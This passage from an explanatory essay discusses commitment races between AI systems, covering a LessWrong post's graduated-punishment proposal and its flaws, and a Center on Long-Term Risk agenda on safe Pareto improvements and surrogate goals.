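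Like the blindfold in Chicken, this works only if opponents know about it before they commit. The system also has to recognise a dangerous line of thought before following it very far. Soto thinks many such precautions are useful in practice but doubts that any can remove the underlying trade-off. A policy that adjusts to what it learns about others can lose bargaining power, but one that doesn't adjust can miss something important.

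### An easy solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, uses postponed thinking to support a much more confident claim. It argues that artificial superintelligences (ASIs), meaning AIs far more capable than people, needn't hurry, because a commitment can influence them only once they have simulated the other side. They can think for as long as they like, commit, and only then look at each other's commitments.

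The systems might still ask for too much, so each also commits to a graduated punishment. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie, leaving 49% for the other. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. These punishments feed on each other, but they settle down. If x is the share each ends up with,

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

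so x = 47. They lose 6% of the pie instead of all of it.

The extra punishment discourages greed. Without it, a system could demand 70% in the hope of meeting someone who had asked for only 30%, and still get 49% from someone who had asked for 51%. With it, the system would get only 28% in the second case. But the more moderate side would get only 9%, and losses grow quickly as demands rise. If both sides demand 60%, each gets 20%, which happens to match the $2 in Ann and Bill's agreement. If both demand two-thirds or more, neither gets anything.

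The author soon became less sure. On 13 April, he or she added a note to the post giving the solution a 75% chance of working, because two systems might accidentally imagine each other too accurately before committing. Three days later, the author added another note reporting a potentially fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns opponents who have committed to carrying out an ultimatum whatever anyone else does. Suppose a system adds an exception to its policy and yields to such an opponent, but only if the opponent committed before realising that the exception would exist. This avoids ruinous clashes with opponents who are already committed, and it seems to give nobody a reason to commit in order to benefit from the exception. But if other systems reason in the same way, committing pays for anyone who does it without knowing that it pays, which restarts the race to commit in ignorance.

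Another participant argued in the comments that refusing a rock still punishes the earlier decision to become one. The author came to think this might better explain why races would end fairly, if simple reasoners can anticipate how more complex ones will respond. The author still thinks the graduated punishments might work, but now only to stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

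### What the parties need to share beforehand

None of these devices ends the regress unless the parties already share something. Boomerang needs a common clock and a system everyone trusts. The graduated punishments need demands already close together, and open-minded updatelessness needs some agreement about what counts as a new possibility. Ann and Bill must agree on a fallback, or on a way of choosing one, and be able to bind themselves to it.

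Safe Pareto improvements require less than an agreement about shares, though. If Ann and Bill can't settle on a fallback, they are no worse off for trying, as long as their demands stay the same. Ann could still restart the regress by committing to demand $9 from anyone who signs. Bill would then want to sign only if she would have demanded just as much without his signature, which is hard to check because it's about something that didn't happen.

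DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players can check this from each other's programs. In the 2026 agenda, DiGiovanni treats this assumption as an open problem and suggests that surrogate goals might avoid it, since an opponent would need to verify only that the goal had changed. The model also assumes that players commit independently. Unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that the main argument survives when one player commits first, but DiGiovanni says this needs more careful checking.

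According to the agenda, advanced AI systems will probably use safe Pareto improvements by default, but this is not overwhelmingly likely. The main risk it identifies is that AI systems or their developers will accidentally rule them out early. For instance, developers might forbid a system from changing its values without human approval. This is a sensible precaution against other dangers, but it could stop the system from adopting a surrogate goal when it can't consult anyone.

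The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current AI models recommend commitments of this kind, study when each side would prefer to take part, and prepare to hand some of the research to AI systems. DiGiovanni reports that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

The agenda also mentions single combat as a historical precedent, in which two champions fight in place of their armies and both sides accept the result. This saves lives only if the army whose champion lost goes home, and an army that still expects to win a battle has good reason to stay unless something binds it to leave.
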